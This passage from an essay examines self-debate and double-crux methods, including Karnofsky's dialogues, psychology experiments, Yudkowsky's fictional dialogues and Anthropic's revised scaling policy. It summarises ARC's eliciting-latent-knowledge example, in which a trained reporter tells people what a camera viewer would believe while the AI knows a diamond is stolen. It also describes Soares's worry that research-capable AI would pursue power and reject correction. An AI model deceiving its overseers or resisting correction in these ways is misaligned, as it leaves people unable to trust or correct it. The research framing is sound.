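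The most enthusiastic account is *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*, a post by someone who credits the exercise with ending several long-standing problems within two weeks, including a phobia of bees and flies. The writer stresses that the outcome shouldn't feel "pre-ordained" and that arguments have to carry emotional weight. In the post's example, a part of the writer called Realist worries that failing to get an internship would prove a lack of promise as an AI safety researcher. A part called Fire answers with four arguments. Then a third part, Concern, interrupts, afraid that anyone who stops feeling bad about the state of the world will become callous. Fire replies that they will fight just as hard, and the dialogue ends without a response from Concern.

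In the comments, another user describes a debate about taking a cold shower between two sides called Comfort and Comet King. Comfort screams inwardly, Comet King argues that small discomforts now will help avoid greater ones later, and the user takes the shower. The user says that this account leaves out some of the conversation, but as written it looks very much like what worried Salamon, since only Comet King gives any arguments.

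NUH is more articulate than Comfort, but he has a similar disadvantage at the end because he feels that something has gone wrong and can't say which step went wrong. According to *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*, a conflict isn't resolved until every part of the person fully agrees, and the writer notices any remaining disagreement as a small emptiness in the stomach. Such a feeling can show that a disagreement remains but not what it is about, so someone looking for a crux still has to put it into words.

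### Experiments on arguing with oneself

Psychologists have tested several parts of this process, though none of the experiments below measured whether people found their cruxes.

*Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (2017) is the study closest to Karnofsky's method. Zavala and Kuhn asked 60 undergraduates to write about two candidates for mayor of a troubled city. Everyone received the same information about the city's problems and the candidates' plans. Some students wrote a dialogue between two television commentators, while others wrote an essay on the merits of each candidate. The dialogues contained more distinct ideas than the essays, and they more often compared the candidates and linked their plans to the city's problems.

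This is good evidence that the form helps people consider more ideas. But a crux is an idea that the conclusion depends on, and a longer list of ideas can make the cruxes harder to identify. The students were also writing about unfamiliar candidates, and someone who has argued about utilitarianism for years may gain less from being made to think of the other side.

People also judge an argument differently when they believe it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche and colleagues had participants solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments on the same problems, but one of the arguments was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer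 had been wrong, so they weren't simply dismissing arguments they thought were someone else's.

Writing both parts of a dialogue may not bring the same benefit, even though NUH can treat UH's arguments as another person's. The participants became more critical because they really believed that the arguments weren't theirs, while Karnofsky always knows that he wrote UH's lines. The last step of his writing process, showing drafts to other people, avoids this problem. Publishing the dialogues did too, since the Kantian reader questioned the ranking of worlds that both Holdens had accepted.

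Imagining someone else's view can still help, at least with numbers. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022), Van de Calseyde and Efendić ran five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants estimated a quantity, then estimated it again as someone they often disagree with would. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the average when people guessed twice from their own view, or when they made the second estimate as someone they often agree with.

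Averaging two guesses helps most when one is too high and the other is too low. If the true number is 100 and someone guesses 80 and then 130, the average is 105, which is closer than either guess. If the second guess is 85, the average is 82.5, and most of the error remains. Imagining a person one disagrees with probably makes the second guess more likely to err in the opposite direction from the first.

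Karnofsky's plan to split the $1 billion looks a little like such an average. The researchers could check each estimate against a correct answer, but nobody can do that for the value of an extra life. A person can also average two views without learning why they differ. If UH would spend all the money on extinction risk and NUH would spend none of it, a split settles how to spend the money but does not resolve the crux.

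The least encouraging result for self-debate comes from research on devil's advocates. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people assigned to argue against it. The sincere dissenters led others to produce more and better solutions to the problem. In a related experiment that Nemeth published with other colleagues the same year, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of further support for the view they already held, which may be one reason for the difference.

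Karnofsky seems to have an answer to this, because NUH's doubts are his own, which makes NUH closer to a sincere dissenter than to an actor. But sincerity may not be enough. One of the devil's advocates that Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested really held the assigned position, and the group knew it. This advocate still stimulated the group less than an ordinary dissenter did. Being assigned the role apparently weakened the effect of the dissent.

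The experiment measured an advocate's effect on other people, who may discount what the advocate says because they know it is a performance. The result may not apply to someone arguing alone, who has no such audience. Yet Karnofsky did give NUH the role of raising initial or basic objections for UH to answer. That role excluded the stronger objections, which he also sincerely held.

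## Other dialogues by rationalist and alignment writers

Karnofsky decided how strong NUH's objections would be. Other rationalists have written dialogues too, as have researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Some also invented their opponents, while others assigned someone to object or argued with a person who really disagreed.

### Invented characters

LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* page collects fictional dialogues and explains that characters with different viewpoints are sometimes the best way to illustrate a concept. Several of its examples are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless alignment research gets much further first.

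Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) takes place in a world where people build aircraft and rockets but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at a mathematical institute that stands in for MIRI. She worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, and she studies idealised cannonballs, hoping to become less confused. Alfonso doesn't see how cannonballs are relevant. He asks whether she can prove that no rocket with steering fins would reach the Moon, and she asks him to sketch his own rocket's path. He replies, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon." When she asks for more detail, he refuses because winds vary and fuel is limited.

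Alfonso then makes the better point that a pilot who drifts off course can steer back. Beth answers that steering fins may stop working at great heights, so a pilot could make small corrections but couldn't correct a large error. This looks like a double crux, because whether Alfonso needs Beth's mathematics depends on whether pilots can fix large errors in flight. But when he asks why the fins would fail, Beth says they can go into that too and returns to her request for a sketch.

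Readers noticed the gap, and one wrote out an argument that a sceptic about MIRI would make but that Beth never has to answer: researchers could build AI systems slightly smarter than people, contain them, and learn from how they behave. Another reader thought that real AI researchers were far more competent than the engineers in the story, and came away less convinced by MIRI's research. A third complained that the dialogue has a humble person who is right arguing at great length with a smug person who is wrong. A defender replied that it was meant only to explain how MIRI sees its work, not to argue that MIRI is correct. The dialogue did that for at least one reader, who had assumed that MIRI's odd mathematical problems were failures it expected in real AI systems, but came to understand them as signs that some basic theory was missing.

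Yudkowsky used the form again in 2025, in a much longer dialogue between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius. Trapaucius once seeded a planet with simple life. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, its "fleshlings" were making bows and arrows. Klurl fears that they may have become dangerous since. Trapaucius says they could never build a nuclear weapon, because their muscles are too weak to spin a centrifuge fast enough to enrich uranium. Klurl answers that they could build something else to spin it.

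Trapaucius gets one good argument when he reveals that fleshlings think ten million times more slowly than robots. Klurl has to stop and recalculate, and finds that 20,000 years still leaves time for about 60 trillion sequential mental steps, which he thinks is enough. But Trapaucius can't win, because every reader knows that humans built nuclear weapons.

One critic mocked Yudkowsky's dialogue between Klurl and Trapaucius with a parody in which two characters discuss what number a random device will show next. One fears it will be 8,888,888,888, and the other gives silly reasons why it won't. When that number comes up, the first character claims to have been right all along. Someone else defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Klurl mostly says Trapaucius is too confident and makes few predictions of his own.

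A more serious complaint is about the robots' second debate, over whether the fleshlings would let their maker correct their values. Trapaucius thinks they would, since obeying one's creator is the simplest and most natural way for any mind to think. A reader objected that people who are hopeful about today's AI don't argue this. They think a language model has already learned from human writing what it means to follow instructions, and further training points the model at that concept. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a number of effective altruists still hadn't understood that training data determines little about an AI's motives. He didn't expect to persuade the view's main proponents, but hoped to reach the people who listen to them.

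Trapaucius may be a fair portrait of somebody, but a reader with a better argument than his can't learn from the dialogue where they and Yudkowsky disagree. NUH has an advantage over Alfonso and Trapaucius here, because Karnofsky is tempted by what NUH says.

### Assigned roles

The Alignment Research Center, a small research group founded by Paul Christiano, used two roles called builder and breaker in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't check for themselves. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief fooled the camera, the AI might know the diamond was gone while the people watching the video thought it was safe.

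The builder proposes a way to train the AI, and the breaker looks for a case in which it would fail. The first round goes like this:

1. The builder suggests adding a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder cases.
2. The breaker describes two reporters that this training could produce. One translates what the AI knows into an answer. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.
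3. In training, both give the same answers, because people chose only cases they could judge correctly. The training therefore can't favour the honest reporter.
4. The breaker then imagines a thief who puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The second reporter says that the diamond is safe.

The builder has to try again, for example by penalising complicated reporters in the hope that the honest one is simpler. The breaker answers that if the AI understands the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge could be harder than imitating a human viewer.

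Each round exposes an assumption that the proposal depends on. The first proposal works only if training happens to produce the honest reporter rather than another that fits the data equally well, so that assumption is a crux for anyone who supports the proposal. But the breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, and one could reasonably think some of these failures will never happen. The method can therefore turn up cruxes that aren't in much doubt, like the belief that one isn't dreaming.

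In experiments, devil's advocates influence a group less than sincere dissenters do. That matters less here, because anyone can check whether the two reporters would give the same answers in training, whatever the breaker believes. The centre also opened the builder's role to outsiders in early 2022, when it offered prizes for new proposals and received 197.

UH and NUH sometimes play a similar game. UH proposes a principle, and NUH finds a case where it gives a terrible result, such as World E, where 10¹⁸ people suffer horribly. In the diamond game, a builder who can't answer a counterexample has to change the proposal, but UH accepts World E and keeps his principle, because he and NUH never agreed on what would count as a failure.

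### Real partners

In 2023, LessWrong introduced Dialogues, a feature that lets two or more people write in a shared document, see what the others are typing, and then publish the result. One reader thought the format should let conversations branch. The reader argued that most disagreements have a root cause, but that people in a single thread end up summarising or ignoring some of each other's points before they reach it.

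The site's team then tried to find people worth pairing. *New LessWrong feature* (2023) announced Dialogue Matching, which let users privately tick the names of people they would like to talk to and told them only if the interest was mutual. To help users choose, it showed whose writing they had upvoted most over the past 18 months and how often they had agreed with it. Suggested topics came mainly from a poll in which people had voted on which disagreements they wanted to see debated and given their own views. The team hoped eventually to find pairs who respected each other but held opposite views on a topic that others cared about.

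Some users found the secrecy annoying because they were notified that somebody wanted to talk, but not told who or why. Others were willing to talk but had no topic in mind. One user never messaged their top matches for fear of distracting them from useful alignment research. Another found that people could match with themselves, and the team quickly removed this option.

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted Dialogues in November 2023, in time for a week of debate about where to donate. Its staff suggested that users ask for help to "clarify my cruxes", and warned that they might remove the feature if few people used it. People have continued to publish dialogues, at least on LessWrong. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a speaker explains how their view of AI has changed twice. Until 2012, they thought that an AI better than humans at every kind of thinking would also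 be better at morality. From 2016 to 2023, they saw game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI can have strategic skill without moral skill. In 2025–2026 they still believe this, but now think that the most efficient way to build a capable AI involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier. The crux for the speaker's new optimism is therefore how developers build capable AI.

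On 16 January 2014, eight years before he wrote NUH's lines, Karnofsky argued about future lives in a meeting with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* contains a summary that Karnofsky wrote and the other two edited. A misunderstanding about the term "existential risk" takes up much of the first nine pages of the transcript. Karnofsky took it to mean an event that would wipe out humanity more or less at once, while the others also included any path on which humanity falls far short of its potential, such as never settling space. Karnofsky writes both UH and NUH, so they never misunderstand each other like this, but their dialogue also can't show him that other people use a word differently.

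Early in the conversation, Karnofsky agreed for the sake of argument that the far future matters more than anything else. In his 2022 dialogue, he recommends doing the same to readers who doubt a step in the argument. Even so, he argued that doing good without worrying much about the far future might be the best way to improve it, because people have a poor record of predicting the future. So the disagreement can't have been only about the value of future lives. When Muehlhauser suggested that they differed over how much anyone can work out about the future, Karnofsky called this "our main disagreement".

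Later, Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of how AI would develop were a "necessary and sufficient cause" of the dispute, and Karnofsky said they might be. Yudkowsky's question is very close to asking for a double crux. UH and NUH don't argue about either subject, because Karnofsky deliberately separated their question from beliefs about the world.

Yudkowsky also tried to state Karnofsky's position well enough that Karnofsky would accept it as his own, which rationalists call an ideological Turing test. Karnofsky told him to water it down a little, then agreed with the weaker version and added to it. Someone writing both sides of a debate can't learn anything from this test because they can't fail it.

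According to MIRI, the three men also discussed whether causing a number of future lives to exist is worth at least 10% as much as saving the same number of people today. Karnofsky was less sure than the other two, partly because he trusted thought experiments less. But 10% may have been the wrong threshold. The break-even point for the $1 billion was only 0.5%, so someone could firmly answer "no" and still fund the same work as Yudkowsky.

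Karnofsky had another such discussion with Nate Soares of MIRI and published an account of it in March 2023. Soares had read drafts of Karnofsky's writing on AI risk and thought they left out a key difficulty. The two discussed it at length in writing, and Karnofsky revised his summary until both were reasonably happy with it.

Soares and Karnofsky narrowed their dispute to what happens when developers train an AI to do research good enough to make real progress on alignment. Soares thought the AI would very probably also learn to pursue dangerous aims, such as gaining power, and would not properly learn to accept correction. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. Their disagreement is a crux for any plan to have early AI systems solve alignment, because if Soares is right, those systems will already be dangerous by the time they can help.

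Karnofsky probably could not have found this crux by arguing with himself, at least not at that point. He had already written a series on AI risk without including it, and he needed a long exchange to understand what Soares meant. Once he understood, he could have written Soares's side quite well. But he changed his mind only a little, so finding the crux did not settle the dispute.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, whose results came out in March 2024, put numbers on this kind of progress by asking people how they would change their forecasts if a question came out one way or the other. Suppose Ann puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. They consider a safety test that an AI might fail:

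| | Chance of failure | Forecast if it fails | Forecast if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Ben | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

If the AI passes, the gap shrinks to 14.5 points. If it fails, both become more worried and the gap grows slightly, to 19.5. If the chance of failure is 30%, the average of their two probabilities, the expected gap is 0.3 × 19.5 + 0.7 × 14.5 = 16 points. The test would close about 16% of the disagreement, roughly three times as much as one of the best questions in the real study. It is too early to say whether the answers to those questions will change people's views as much as they predicted.

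### Hostile questions to oneself

In February 2026 Karnofsky published a long defence of a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. He works at Anthropic and led the revision, which he had wanted for about a year. Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause development if the company couldn't make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 drops that implied promise and instead requires the company to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

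About half of the post is questions a critic might ask, followed by Karnofsky's answers. Some of the questions came from other people. He says those who saw the policy before publication had sent him many about how Anthropic was presenting the change. The critic rarely replies to an answer, while NUH does so throughout.

One question is how sure Karnofsky is that the whole industry can't agree to pause. He answers that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if such a pause looked possible, but he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A commenter objected that he was treating political will as beyond Anthropic's control, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky had anticipated the subject but not this objection. It may be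 a crux for him, since he says a realistic chance of a joint pause would change what he wants Anthropic to do.

He came closer with a question about regulators, who might decide that companies' safety promises are empty. He accepted that this is mostly true, and added that "We can't leave this up to the companies" is also true. One commenter agreed so strongly that they wished the sentence came earlier than two-thirds of the way down the post.

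Another question is what the point of a commitment is if the company can revise it at any time. Karnofsky replies that the revision took a year of hard work, so "anytime" is hardly accurate. He wants people to judge a change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. This didn't satisfy the critics. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

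An observer noticed that critics of the change tended to talk about broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. A leading critic thought both sides were right, in that Anthropic should have dropped a policy it couldn't keep, and people should still hold it accountable for making the promise. The Kantian reader of the 2022 dialogue had made a similar complaint, that both Holdens ranked outcomes and neither asked what people owe one another. Karnofsky admits in the post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave, but none of his questions is about what the company owes to those who relied on it.

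He also missed a factual objection. He writes that governments haven't come close to requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances, but a commenter pointed out that the European Union's Code of Practice already commits its signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

The list also omits the most personal objection. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and a commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the policy without mentioning how much money the couple stood to make when the company went public. An author is unlikely to raise this objection against himself, and people who read a draft at his company's invitation may not raise it either.
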